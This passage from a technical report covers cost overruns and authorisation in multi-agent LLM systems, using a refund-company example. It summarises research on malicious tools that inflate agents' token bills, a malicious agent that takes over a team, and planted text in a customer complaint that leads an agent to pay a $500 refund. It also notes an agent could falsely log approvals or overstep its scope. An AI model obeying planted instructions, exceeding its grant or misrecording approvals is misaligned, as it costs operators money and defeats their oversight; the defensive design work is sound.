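The largest reported loss, about $2,150 from one user, accounts for much of the catalogue's dollar total. Another user spent $235 in four days on Claude Code because the program looped while compacting its conversation history. Developers often fixed faults within days of a report, but Khan found no case where someone prevented an overrun before any user had paid for it.

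The catalogue can't show how common overruns are. Khan chose popular projects that offered a cost or token limit, or had a complaint about overspending, and searched them for terms such as "runaway" and "infinite loop". A second search of 20 popular projects, chosen without those terms, found possible cases in 12. Only one person classified these cases, often from the title and first comment.

The division by cause is also uncertain. When two people independently sorted the 110 entries into eight causes, their agreement had a kappa of 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They identified only two causes reliably, and neither was retry loops or fan-out. It seems safe to conclude that both problems recur across separate projects, but not that retry loops are about two and a half times as common as fan-out. Most of the losses are bills for using models, so the catalogue is weak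 evidence about repeated refunds or emails.

### Attacks that run up the bill

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced much larger factors in *Beyond Max Tokens*. They modified tool servers to withhold an answer until the agent had completed a series of long, useless steps. The agent usually still gave the user a correct answer, so checking only the answer would have missed the attack. On one benchmark, Mistral Large wrote an average of 57,255 tokens per query, compared with 87 with the unmodified server. That factor of 658 is the highest they report, and the lowest across six models and two benchmarks was 65.5.

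The paper describes this as an increase in cost per query, but the figure counts only output tokens. Providers also charge for the text a model reads, so the total bill could increase by a quite different factor. The tests were run in a simulator, using requests that needed a single tool.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, measured the cost of reading. If a host keeps each tool result in the conversation, the model reads it again on every later call, and the provider charges for it again. With an initial prompt of P tokens and tool results of T tokens each, the total input over N model calls is:

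N × P + N(N − 1)/2 × T

If P and T are both 1,000, ten calls use 55,000 input tokens in total and twenty calls use 210,000, so doubling the number of calls almost quadruples the input. A malicious tool can exploit this by returning padded results and giving the agent reasons to call again.

The largest factor in these experiments was 14,293, but it is relative to the first model call in the same session. By that measure, the ordinary twenty-call session above has a factor of 210 without an attacker. The dollar figures are easier to interpret. At list prices, the most expensive attack session cost $3.40, which is 136 times as much as the most expensive benign one ($0.025).

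Deleting old tool results reduced success to 2 of 12 on tasks that depended on earlier results. Compressing them preserved 10 or 11 of the 12, depending on the provider.

*OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on agents that software companies run for their customers. A malicious customer supplied a status-checking tool and asked the agent to confirm that a background process had finished before ending the task. While other updates kept arriving, the tool truthfully reported that the process was still pending, so the agent checked again. In one example, a task that normally took five calls took 200 and stopped only because the test had a limit of 200 iterations. The factor of 40 therefore depends on that limit as much as on the agent's behaviour. The highest factor was 93.88, measured in API requests on tasks the researchers had selected.

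This pattern could easily arise without an attacker. If the manager asks the coordinator to finish only when every refund has settled, and settlement takes two days, the billing agent might check thousands of times. Ordinary code that waits for a notice from the payment system would avoid these repeated checks.

*Clawdrain* (Dong and Lu, 2026) tested a malicious add-on in a full installation of the agent program OpenClaw, with real billing. The median total input was between 2.74 and 16.40 times that of normal requests. These factors are much lower than those from the simulator, partly because they count input instead of output. A full installation also reads its standing instructions and the descriptions of its add-ons on every call, which raises the baseline. Some models weakened the attack by writing a short script to do the repetitive work.

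| Experiment | What it counts | Baseline | Highest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Output tokens per query | Same queries with an honest tool server | 658 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Total input tokens in a session | First model call of that session | 14,293 |
| Yu and colleagues | API requests | Runs without the attack, or with no updates pending | 93.88 |
| Dong and Lu | Total input tokens | Normal requests to the same model | 16.40 |

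Ranking these attacks by the last column would be a mistake. The experiments test loops between an agent and its tools, usually with one agent, so applying the results to delegation is an inference. The inference is reasonable because each sub-agent runs the same kind of loop and several may use the same bad tool. But a sub-agent may have a shorter history or a tighter limit on its turns, and a coordinator may stop waiting for it, so multiplying 658 by 25 specialists would not give a credible estimate.

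### Measurements with several agents

*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) measured amplification through delegation directly. The researchers used teams of four agents with no coordinator. Each agent did part of a task and passed the rest to another. The facts needed for an answer were spread among the agents, and one randomly chosen agent was malicious. The researchers ran 20 tasks five times each.

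Without an attack, the teams using GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 2.91 hand-offs, 24,440 input tokens and 45 seconds per task. The table gives the increase over those averages.

| What the malicious agent did | Hand-offs | Input tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always passed the task to the least capable agent | 6.7× | 3.7× | 2.7× |
| Had other agents keep sending the task back | 12.3× | 3.5× | 2.4× |
| Padded the task with extra text | 1.4× | 7.7× | 1.3× |
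| Declared itself the coordinator | 12.3× | 5.8× | 2.7× |

The number of hand-offs is a poor guide to cost. Sending the task back and forth caused about 36 hand-offs but multiplied input tokens by only 3.5, while padding caused more than twice that increase with hardly any extra hand-offs. A limit on hand-offs would catch the first attack but miss the second, so it makes sense to limit tokens as well.

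These averages include only the 63% to 69% of runs in which the task reached the malicious agent, so the average increase across all runs was probably smaller. The agents worked one at a time, so the experiment didn't measure parallel fan-out. It also didn't count calls to outside APIs. For a system like the five-by-five example, the multiplication above gives the maximum number of calls, but the operator has to measure normal use on the system itself.

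### Limiting the whole task

A common precaution is a rate limit, which restricts how many calls a key or an agent can make in a given time. Suppose each of the 25 specialists has its own key and may make ten calls a minute. In the worst case, each makes 108 calls, including reruns, so all 2,700 calls could go through in about eleven minutes without any key exceeding its limit.

A rate limit controls how fast a key can make calls. A key limited to ten calls a minute can still make 14,400 in a day, and each new agent with its own key adds to the total.

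Putting all the agents on one key would spread the same 2,700 calls over about four and a half hours, but it wouldn't stop them, and unrelated tasks would have to wait behind them. If the agents' hosts treat a rate-limit refusal as an ordinary failure, they may retry the refused calls and create more traffic.

A limit per originating task counts every call that follows from one request, whichever agent or key makes it. If the five-by-five task has a limit of 150 calls, the gateway refuses the 151st, even if it is that agent's first call. The limit allows 50 repeat calls and blocks the other 2,550. Rate limits still help protect the API from sudden load.

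A single limit of 150 calls is too loose for the refund request. After 40 reads, the agents could use the remaining 110 calls for $50 refunds and pay out $5,500. The rule of one refund per listed customer still has to apply.

Limiting the number of calls also fails to limit spending when calls vary in cost. Khan gave a retry loop a budget of $0.0054 and found that the built-in turn or step limits of three agent frameworks let it exceed that budget by up to 1,395%. A task with variable costs therefore also needs a spending limit.

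*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) claims that mixing agent frameworks makes it impossible to attribute the total cost. That seems too strong if all calls pass through one gateway and carry the same task identifier, though a counter inside one framework will miss calls made through the others.

The shared count has to stay correct when agents act in parallel, or several could read the same remaining allowance and all use it. No agent should be able to choose the task identifier, because a sub-agent could then get a fresh allowance by declaring a new task. The gateway should issue the identifier when the manager submits her request and reject any call without a valid one. Her requests also need an overall limit, or she could get around the limit for one task by submitting it again.

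## Recording who authorised a call

A shared count can cap the calls that the manager's request causes, but it doesn't show who was behind each one. Logs often give a single name per call, and a reader may take that name as the answer to four separate questions:

- Who asked for the task?
- Which agent decided to make this call?
- Whose credential did the call use?
- Who approved it?

When a person clicks a button on a website, the answer to all four questions is usually that person, so recording one name is enough. In the refund system, each question can have a different answer.

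### Three refunds in two logs

Suppose the billing agent pays three refunds one morning. The manager's request led to one, a line planted in a customer's complaint led to another, and a supervisor in the retention department ordered the third through a different coordinator. With a shared service account, the billing API's log looks like this:

| Time | Account | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
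| 10:02:11 | billing-service | Refund $50 to customer 1182 | Paid |
| 10:02:14 | billing-service | Refund $500 to customer 7731 | Paid |
| 10:02:19 | billing-service | Refund $120 to customer 2045 | Paid |

Every line is accurate. The $500 might attract attention, but the account's limit is $500, so nothing marks the payment as wrong. A record that answers all four questions would look like this:

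| Refund | Who asked | Which agent decided | Whose credential | Who approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 to 1182 | Manager, request 881 | Billing agent, instructed by the refund coordinator | Billing service account | Manager, through her list and $50 limit |
| $500 to 7731 | Manager, request 881 | Billing agent, instructed by the refund coordinator | Billing service account | Nobody |
| $120 to 2045 | Retention supervisor, request 902 | Billing agent, instructed by the retention coordinator | Billing service account | Retention supervisor |

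An investigator can spot the $500 payment because its approval is missing. But the record still traces the payment to the manager, because the planted text took effect inside her task. To find the complaint, the investigator also needs to know what the agents had read. Surapani and colleagues therefore use one graph for who passed authority to whom and another for where content came from. Their description of a tool call is a good list of fields to log: the chain of principals, the operation, its target, its arguments, the delegated scope, the time and session, and evidence of where the content came from.

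Software outside the models should fill in these fields, because the billing agent could write "approved by the manager" in its log entry whether or not the manager had approved. The gateway can record which program authenticated, which request identifier came with the call, and which rule allowed the call.

### Impersonation and delegation

If the agent uses the manager's token, the billing log can record her name. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020) calls this impersonation, because within the rights that the token covers, nobody receiving it can tell the agent from the manager. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the token identifies both the agent and the manager.

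| Credential on the call | Whom the billing log identifies | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Billing service account | The billing agent's account | Who asked |
| Manager's token (impersonation) | The manager | That an agent made the call |
| Token for both (delegation) | The manager and the billing agent | Whether anyone approved this refund |

With impersonation, unlike with a shared service account, the API checks the manager's own rights, so an agent can't do anything she couldn't do herself. Impersonation also works with older APIs that expect one name per token, and an authorization server (the program that issues tokens) can restrict the token's scope and lifetime or allow only one use. But if planted text causes a $500 refund, the log will record the manager as the person who paid it. She would then have to prove that she didn't, and that log would contain no evidence to help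 her.

### Token exchange, step by step

Jones's document is also known as RFC 8693, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical rules. It extends OAuth, the most common framework for issuing access tokens. In the refund system it could work as follows:

1. The manager signs in and gives the coordinator her task. The coordinator obtains a token with the manager as its subject and the coordinator as the actor. Only the billing agent should accept it.
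2. The coordinator's host sends the task and this token to the billing agent's host.
3. The billing agent's host asks the authorization server for a token it can use at the billing API. It submits the token it received (the subject token) along with one that proves its own identity (the actor token), and specifies the API and the scope it wants.
4. The server validates both tokens and checks its policy on who may act for whom.
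5. If the policy allows it, the server issues a new token, which the host presents to the billing API.

The new token's contents might look like this:

```json
{
  "sub": "manager@shop.example",
  "aud": "https://billing.shop.example",
  "scope": "refund",
  "exp": 1791374400,
  "act": {
    "sub": "billing-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "coordinator" }
  }
}
```

The `sub` field holds the subject, the person the call is made for. The `aud` field holds the audience, the API that should accept the token, and `exp` holds the time the token expires. The outer `act` holds the current actor, and the inner one holds the earlier actor. Each further handover would add a new outer `act`, so the oldest actor is always the most deeply nested.

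If the host submits the manager's token without one of its own, the result can only be impersonation. Submitting both doesn't guarantee a token that identifies both, because Jones leaves the token's contents to the server's policy. A team that relies on token exchange should decode a few of the tokens its server issues to see whom they identify.

The subject token can also include a `may_act` field, which identifies who may become the actor. If the coordinator's token from step 1 included `"may_act": {"sub": "billing-agent"}`, the server could refuse to let the mail agent exchange it. The standard allows the server to use this field but doesn't require it to. Without this check or an equivalent policy, a server might accept the manager's token from any agent that can prove its own identity, and the new token would then record a handover that never happened.

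### Why earlier agents don't count

Jones requires an API to consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor when deciding whether to allow a call. Earlier actors are "informational only".

Suppose the company wants to refuse any refund request that began at its public chat desk. Under this rule, the billing API can't reject a call because a chat agent appears among the nested actors. The authorization server has to apply the restriction during the exchange, by refusing to issue the token or by narrowing its scope. The API can act on the scope because scope is a top-level field.

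The nested entries are relatively weak evidence, even though they seem to be the most useful part of the token. The server's signature stops anyone from altering them later, but it doesn't prove that the coordinator agreed to the handover, because the standard doesn't require each agent to sign its own step. The standard also doesn't specify whether an agent that exchanges a token twice should appear twice, so two correct servers could produce different histories of the same events. An investigator can use the nested entries as good leads, but they are a poor basis for releasing money.

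The `act` field also holds only information about identity. An expiry time has no meaning there, and neither would the manager's $50 limit, so even a complete list of actors doesn't show what each was allowed to do.

Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that token exchange has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating an actor chain over several exchanges. They propose six profiles to supply these rules and strengthen the history. Their proposal is a draft from June 2026, so for now a company has to choose its own rules and make sure all its servers follow them.

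### How the chain gets lost

Forwarding a token is the simplest way to lose the delegation chain. If the billing agent passes on the coordinator's token to an API that accepts it, the API's log records the coordinator as the actor. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) lists this as an accountability problem, because the final service's logs may show a different source and identity from the server that forwarded the request. Forwarding can also bypass rate limits and other controls that depend on the token going to the intended service.

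The opposite mistake is for the billing agent to request a new token in its own name. The server then issues a flat token, with the billing agent as its subject and no actors. This token is valid and may have a suitably narrow scope, but it doesn't record the manager, so nobody can trace the calls back to her from the log, even though every call was authenticated. In O'Reilly's article on delegation, an analyst's assistant asks a summarising agent to work on customer transactions, and the summarising agent gets the data although no policy granted it access.

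If the coordinator drops the $50 limit from its summary, the tokens still correctly identify the manager, the coordinator and the billing agent, but they don't reveal the omission. To expose it, the gateway can keep a copy of each message between agents alongside the limits the manager submitted. An investigator can then compare the two and find the handover where the limit was lost.

The chain is also likely to break between companies. Suppose the refund company uses an outside firm to send its emails. The firm has its own authorization server and no reason to trust the refund company's internal token. *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (DeCock, 2026) describes a standard for this case. The refund company's server exchanges the internal token for a short-lived grant addressed to the mail firm's server, which checks the grant and issues a token for the mail firm's API. The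 IETF (2026) called for final comments on this specification by 11 May. DeCock, who works for a company that sells identity software, reported in August that the IETF's steering group had approved it.

Even then, the mail firm probably shouldn't receive the whole chain, since the names of internal agents and services could help an attacker. In a separate draft that DeCock describes, the sending server removes details the partner doesn't need. The refund company keeps the full record, and the mail firm logs a shorter version. The two companies should agree on an identifier that both log, or they may find it hard to match an email to the request that caused it.

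### What MCP and A2A require

In the MCP version of 28 July 2026, authorisation is optional. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) recommends its OAuth rules for servers that agents reach over the web. For servers that run as local programs, it recommends taking credentials from the surrounding environment instead. A local tool may therefore run with whatever key somebody put on the machine, and the key alone doesn't identify who asked. Inckot, in *Who's Driving?*, puts the share of MCP servers that still use static keys at 53%, without giving a source. (He works for Runlayer, which sells a gateway for MCP traffic.)

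If a server uses the OAuth rules, the client must send a token with every request, and the server must check that the token was issued for that server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids the server from forwarding that token to another API. To call that API, the server needs a separate token from the API's authorization server.

This rule prevents forwarded tokens but still allows flat ones. The refund company's Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can comply by calling the billing API with a token for its own service account. Token exchange (RFC 8693) would preserve the manager's identity, but it isn't on MCP's list of the standards it builds on. Inckot found no built-in delegation chain in the November 2025 version, and the July 2026 version doesn't seem to have added one. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six refinements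 to authorisation, which mostly clarify which server issued what, and finds no fundamentally new concepts.

A2A leaves a similar gap, since the authentication it requires identifies only the calling program. An agent can pause a task to request authorisation, but AGNTCY, which offers an identity system to fill this gap, points out that the specification deliberately does not define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. If the billing agent pauses before a $500 refund and the manager approves, the log might show only that the task resumed. It should also record the customer, the amount and when the manager's permission expires. Proving that the manager gave the approval is a separate problem for the design of the approval gate.

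In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) similarly find that both protocols standardise authentication between endpoints and fairly coarse scopes. A company can follow both specifications in full and still have the first of the two refund logs.

### Transaction tokens for agents

A transaction token is a short-lived signed token that accompanies one request through a company's internal services, recording who started it and some of its parameters. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes adding information about the agents involved. Each agent should get a replacement token before it calls the next service. The table shows how the fields would change in the refund system, assuming the manager's original token already lists the coordinator as her actor.

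| Field | Coordinator's token | Billing agent's replacement |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` (subject) | Manager | Manager |
| `act` (agent that got the original access token) | Coordinator | Coordinator |
| `originator` | Coordinator | Coordinator |
| `current_actor` | Coordinator | Billing agent |
| `hop_count` | 1 | 2 |
| `req_wl` (programs that requested tokens) | Gateway | Gateway, billing agent |

Under RFC 8693, the `act` field identifies the current actor, but in Raut's design it keeps its original value. Someone who read the replacement token according to RFC 8693 would wrongly attribute the billing agent's call to the coordinator.

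Raut also wants APIs to consider the originating agent when they judge a chain, which RFC 8693 doesn't allow for nested actors. The billing API could then refuse a refund that started at the chat desk. To make this safer, the token service must not rely on an agent's own claims for any field that affects authorisation. But it can update those fields only when an agent requests a replacement token. Raut requires agents to request one where a company enforces rules on the number of hops or on how well it has verified each agent, and otherwise only recommends it. If the billing agent doesn't request a replacement, the token will still list the coordinator as the current actor.

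The proposal's 22 May 2026 version is an individual draft, so no IETF working group has adopted it, and it expires on 23 November unless Raut renews it. The underlying specification for transaction tokens is further along but also unfinished. Potaroo's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts* lists it as a working-group draft in its eighth numbered revision, dated 2 March.

The OAuth working group has put delegation to automated agents on its IETF work programme, but the slides listed for its July meeting include none on Raut's draft (IETF, 2026). DeCock mentions a count of more than 70 drafts proposed to the group. Building a system around any one draft's field names would therefore be risky. A company can log the same facts under its own names and convert the names later.

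### Testing what a platform records

A company that runs its agents on a hosted platform, such as Amazon Bedrock, can run a small test to see what its logs contain. Two employees each ask the same coordinator to refund one cent to a test account. One of them then requests a refund that the approver turns down. A colleague who wasn't involved tries to answer the four questions for each attempt, using only the logs.

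If the two employees' refunds look identical, the platform or the company's own code lost the user's identity before the call reached the API. If the refused refund left no trace, no one can confirm from the log that the approval gate works. The records may also be split, with the agent's steps in the platform's trace and the payment in the billing provider's log. Someone then has to check that the two share an identifier, because matching them by time may work for three test refunds but is unlikely to work for thousands.

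Inckot describes a design for Runlayer's gateway that could make the test easier to pass. It stores each delegation as a separate record of who delegated, who received the authority, and when the delegation starts and expires. Each change to the record creates an audit entry. An investigator can then look up a delegation even after every token issued under it has expired.

### Making changes to the log visible

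The record is only useful if nobody can quietly rewrite it. A common protection is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from some data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different hash. Each log entry is stored with a hash that depends on the entry and on the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the i-th entry, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data. Suppose the log has 120 entries, one for each of the manager's API calls, and someone changes entry 57 from $500 to $50. When an auditor recomputes the hashes, the one for entry 57 no longer matches the stored hash. Every later hash depends on that one, so replacing the stored hash for entry 57 alone wouldn't hide the change.

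An administrator who can rewrite the whole file can still recompute hashes 57 to 120, because the formula contains no secret. The altered log will then pass the check. Deleting the end of the log is even easier. If someone removes the last 20 entries, the remaining 100 still pass the check, and nothing in them shows that entries are missing.

The usual remedy is to regularly send the latest hash and the number of entries to a separate system that the people who run the log cannot change. An auditor who finds 100 entries in the log when the separate system recorded 120 knows that some are missing. Entries added since the latest update are still unprotected. If the gateway sends an update every 50 entries and the log has 120, the last 20 can be deleted without detection. For refunds, it may be worth sending an update after every payment.

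A hash chain can't reveal a call that was never logged or an entry that was false when written. If the billing agent's host bypasses the gateway, the chain will be intact but the log will be missing calls. Comparing the log with the billing provider's statement would expose the difference, for example 41 payments against 40 entries. The gateway should also write an entry before it sends a call and another when the result arrives, because a crash in between could otherwise leave a payment with no entry.

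The company may later have to delete customers' messages, so it can keep their text outside the log and record only a hash of it. Deleting the text then leaves the chain intact. However, a plain hash doesn't hide short, predictable data. With 10,000 customers, anyone can hash all 10,000 customer numbers and see which one matches. The company can prevent this by adding a long random value to each item before hashing it, storing that value with the text, and deleting both together.

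### When the chain is valid and the call is wrong

Suppose the refund company does all of this. The $500 refund to customer 7731 now comes with a signed token that correctly identifies the manager, the coordinator and the billing agent, and the log is complete and unaltered. The manager still never wanted the refund. The chain proves that she passed authority to the coordinator, which passed it to the billing agent, but it can't prove that the call matched what she meant, because none of the signatures covers that.

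Inckot gives an everyday example of this gap. A user asks an agent to summarise recent emails and gives it a token that covers all email functions. The agent reads the emails, then uses the same token to send a new one. Both calls are within scope, and the token contains no record of why the user granted it. Completing a task successfully doesn't show that the agent had permission either, because, as Zhou and Zhang point out, an agent can often reach the same goal by several routes, and permission for one doesn't necessarily cover another.

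One reply is that the token should contain more detail. Raut's example of a transaction token includes an order to buy 100 shares of a particular company, and a refund token could include the customer and the amount. If the billing API compared each call with those fields, it would reject the $500 payment. This is a good reason to turn as much of the manager's request as possible into data that software can check. Tokens that restrict permissions at each handover take the idea further.

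But the manager can state only the limits she thinks of. Her list might include a customer whose bank has already returned the money, and a second $50 payment to that customer would pass every check. She might ask for "a short apology" and get an email that admits legal liability. O'Reilly recommends that an authorisation also include its purpose, which would help in cases like Inckot's, where reading and sending are different actions. But a purpose such as "apologise to the customer" still has to be interpreted, and a model interpreting it can make the same mistake as the agent that wrote the email.

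For this reason, the record should keep the manager's original words next to the limits that software extracted from them. If she disputes a payment, an investigator can see whether she asked for it, whether the software extracted the wrong limits, or whether an agent changed the task later. Surapani and colleagues want people to be able to trace an agent's actions to a person, check them against what that person delegated, and contest them afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably allow all three.

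## Narrowing permissions at each handover

A complete record lets the manager dispute the $500 refund, but only after the company has paid it. To prevent the payment, the company must give the billing agent less authority than its service account holds, and the right amount depends on the task. Narrowing, which the technical literature calls attenuation, means that each delegator passes on no more authority than it holds and no more than the subtask needs.

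### Three rules for a sub-agent's authority

When the billing agent works for the manager, the company could let it use its own permissions, her permissions, or only those that both hold and the subtask needs. Suppose she is allowed to refund any customer up to $200 and to close customers' accounts.

| Rule | What the billing agent may do | Most it could pay out |
|---|---|---|
| Its own permissions | Refund any of 10,000 customers, up to $500 each | $5,000,000 |
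| The manager's permissions | Refund any of 10,000 customers, up to $200 each, and close accounts | $2,000,000 |
| What both hold and the subtask needs | Refund 40 listed customers, up to $50 each | $2,000 |

An agent that uses its own permissions to carry out every request, whoever sent it, is what Hardy called a confused deputy. This is acceptable for a tool anyone may use, such as a currency converter, but not for one that issues refunds.

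With the manager's permissions, the billing agent can't do anything she couldn't, but it can close accounts, which no refund requires. A planted instruction can do more damage when the agent acts for someone more senior. In Costello's ServiceNow test, an ordinary user's ticket took effect with an administrator's privileges because the agent was acting for an administrator.

Granting only the overlap between the two sets of permissions rules out closing accounts, but it still allows $2 million in refunds. The rest of the reduction depends on somebody stating what the subtask needs in a form that software can check.

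The coordinator has no API permissions, so its permissions don't overlap with the billing agent's. It needs a grant from the manager that covers the 40 refunds, even though it only passes the grant on.

### Specialists with access the caller lacks

The overlap rule can also block legitimate work. To refund a customer, the billing agent has to look up the bank account or card the customer paid with. The manager isn't allowed to see those details, so under the overlap rule the agent can't see them while it works for her, and all 40 refunds fail. Eon's specialist with production credentials would have the same problem, since its purpose is to hold access that the main assistant lacks.

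Giving the billing agent its full permissions back would restore the $5 million ceiling. The company can instead put the privileged step into a narrowly defined service that does the following:

1. It accepts a customer number, an amount and the manager's grant.
2. It checks the customer and the amount against the grant.
3. It looks up the bank details and returns the money to the account it came from.
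4. It reports only "paid" or "refused".

The manager and the billing agent now both need permission to request a refund, and neither needs permission to see a bank account, so the permissions they share cover everything the task requires. Zhou and Zhang describe a similar design in which a custodian holds the credentials, validates the grant and carries out the matching operation.

The service has more authority than its callers, as Hardy's compiler did, and is safe only while its operation stays narrow. If a developer adds an option to pay a different account, or an error message that includes the bank details, callers gain some of the access the service was supposed to keep from them.

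This approach also requires the company to know in advance which operations an agent will need. An agent that diagnoses database faults may need different queries each time, and it often can't tell which ones until it has seen some results. The company then has to choose between granting broader access at the start and letting the agent pause to ask for more.

### Asking a server or adding restrictions

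The manager's limits have to be in a credential, or in a record the credential points to. One way is to ask a central authorization server for a narrower token at every handover, as token exchange (RFC 8693) allows. The server can refuse any handover, but it has to be reachable each time. If five workers each start five specialists, this takes 30 exchanges, one for each agent that receives authority.

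Alternatively, the holder of a token can add restrictions before passing it on. This needs no server, but the token's format must let later holders add restrictions and prevent them from removing any.

Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, introduced such a format. It relies on HMAC, a way of computing a fingerprint of some data with a secret key, so that nobody without the key can produce the same fingerprint. The issuer computes a signature from a secret key k and an identifier. Each holder who adds a restriction cᵢ then computes a new signature, using the previous one as the key:

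s₀ = HMAC(k, id)

sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)

A macaroon contains the identifier, all the restrictions so far, and only the latest signature. Suppose the company issues one for refunds with the restrictions "customers on list 881" (c₁) and "at most $50" (c₂), so its signature is s₂. The coordinator adds "customer 1182 only" (c₃), computes s₃, and sends the new macaroon to the billing agent without s₂. The billing API knows k, so it can recompute every signature and compare the last one with s₃. It then checks the refund against all three restrictions.

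To remove c₃, the billing agent would need s₂, which it can't derive from s₃. It can still add a fourth restriction, because that requires only s₃. The coordinator keeps the version with s₂, so narrowing limits the agent that receives the macaroon but not the one that passes it on.

Birgisson and colleagues claim that macaroons are as efficient and easy to deploy as web cookies. Their main drawback is the shared secret, which a service needs to check a macaroon but could also use to forge one, as Prakash (2026) points out in *AIP*. This hardly matters if a single gateway does all the checking, but the refund company wouldn't want to give its secret to the outside firm that sends its emails.

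### Agent Identity Protocol

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) uses public-key signatures instead. Each agent signs the restrictions it adds with its own private key. A service needs only the matching public keys to check the signatures, and those keys can't produce new ones.

In one of Prakash's examples, a coordinator may use any tool, a research agent receives search and browsing, and a short-lived helper receives search alone. Each handover adds a signed block that identifies the two agents, lists the narrower permissions and gives a reason. A service rejects the token if any block widens what an earlier block allowed. (Blocks can also include a spending ceiling, but AIP doesn't add up spending across calls.)

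Prakash tried six kinds of attack, 100 times each, and AIP rejected all 600 attempts. An ordinary signed token stopped four of the six kinds but missed handovers beyond the permitted depth and handovers with an empty reason field. Catching the empty field is a small advantage, because a compromised agent can simply write a false reason. All six attacks break a rule of the format, so the result mostly shows that the software enforces those rules. AIP doesn't address misuse within the permitted scope.

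AIP added 0.22 milliseconds to a tool call over MCP. Creating, narrowing and checking a token for a complete delegation took 2.35 milliseconds, while the two model calls in the same test took about 2.7 seconds. Each handover adds 340 to 380 bytes to the token. These tests ran on one computer, so they leave out network delays, including the time a service may need to fetch another company's public keys. Prakash compared AIP with no authentication and hasn't yet measured it against a real OAuth server.

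### Attenuating Authorization Tokens

Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, proposes a similar design within OAuth. Each token lists the tools its holder may use and can restrict the values of each tool's arguments. In the refund system, a chain might look like this:

| Holder | What the token permits | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Refunds to 40 customers, up to $50 each, and emails to the same 40 | 30 minutes |
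| Billing agent | Refunds to the same 40 customers, up to $50 each | 10 minutes |
| Helper that makes one payment | A refund to customer 1182, up to $50 | 1 minute |

The helper presents the whole chain with its call, and the gateway makes these checks:

1. A trusted issuer signed the coordinator's token.
2. The holder of each token signed the next one.
3. Each later token contains a hash of its parent, expires no later than its parent, and permits no more.
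4. The customer and the amount satisfy the helper's token.
5. The helper signed this particular call, including its arguments, with its own private key.

The hash stops an agent from attaching a token to a different task that grants similar permissions. The signature on the call stops a thief who copies the tokens from using them without the helper's key. If a token contains a type of restriction that the gateway doesn't recognise, the gateway must refuse the call.

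This is close to the capability that Hardy wanted, because the customer's number and the permission to pay that customer arrive together. It works best when the last token is as narrow as the helper's. The billing agent's token covers 40 customers, so planted text could still influence which of them it pays. A misled coordinator could also narrow a token in an attacker's favor, for example by permitting only the attacker's refund. Niyikiza acknowledges this problem, which the limits can't fix, though they cap that refund at $50.

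Neil (2026) raised a different objection in a reply to the proposal's announcement. Creating a narrower token leaves its parents valid, and as far as he could tell, only the last token in a chain requires proof that the presenter holds its key. He asked what would stop an agent at the end of the chain from sending a parent token back to an agent higher up. An agent that receives a token with a task should therefore ask the sender to prove that it holds the matching key.

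Each token is typically 1 to 4 kilobytes. A chain of two or more will often exceed the 4 to 8 kilobytes that common web proxies accept in a request's headers, so Niyikiza recommends sending the chain in the request body. The proposal is an individual draft that expires on 17 December 2026. His company, Tenuo, has an implementation, and formal verification of the narrowing rules is in progress.

### Delay and revocation

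One reason Niyikiza gives for letting holders narrow their own tokens is that it avoids a round trip to the server at each handover. For most agents, the delay alone seems a weak reason. If each exchange takes 50 milliseconds, two handovers add 0.1 seconds, while Prakash's two model calls took 2.7 seconds. The stronger reason is that agents can keep delegating when the server is unavailable or belongs to another company.

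This independence makes it harder to revoke authority, that is, to withdraw it before it expires. If the manager cancels her request, a central server can refuse all further exchanges, although tokens it has already issued may keep working until they expire. If holders narrow their own tokens, no server has a complete list of them, and agents can keep creating new ones until the parent token expires.

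AIP has no working revocation system and relies on tokens that last less than an hour. Niyikiza's proposal also leaves out revocation and recommends short lifetimes. But a billing agent that makes ten refunds a minute would finish all 40 in four minutes, so an hour-long token would not expire soon enough to stop the refunds after the manager cancels. IETF's *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), a September draft for another such token format, builds on an OAuth proposal for publishing token status. A service could use the published list to reject withdrawn tokens, but it would need a recent copy.

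The refund company runs all its agents behind one gateway, so it would probably gain little from offline tokens. The gateway can store the manager's list and give each agent a short-lived token that refers to it. If she cancels, the gateway deletes the entry and the next call fails. Tokens that holders can narrow themselves make more sense when the company deals with the outside mail firm.

### Permitted calls that do harm together

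Suppose the records agent may read only the 40 customers' files and the mail agent may email only those 40 customers. A planted instruction leads the coordinator to have customer 1182's file read and emailed to customer 3310. Because both customers are among the 40, the records agent's token permits the read and the mail agent's token permits the email, so every check described so far would allow the leak.

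Zhou and Zhang note that permission to read a document need not include permission to transmit it. But Niyikiza's tokens don't restrict the order or number of permitted calls, and Surapani and colleagues list the lack of limits on combined actions among the main unresolved gaps in agent authorisation.

Detecting the leak requires a record of earlier calls across all the agents. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, published in August, proposes a gateway that keeps such a record for each session and checks every new call against it. The agents can't alter the record. An agent's authority, or scope, has four parts:

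S = (R, A, D, X)

R is the set of resources it may use, A the types of action it may take, D the classes of data it may handle, and X the pairs of action types that may not occur in the same session. At each handover, the gateway combines the caller's scope with the scope of the receiving agent's role:

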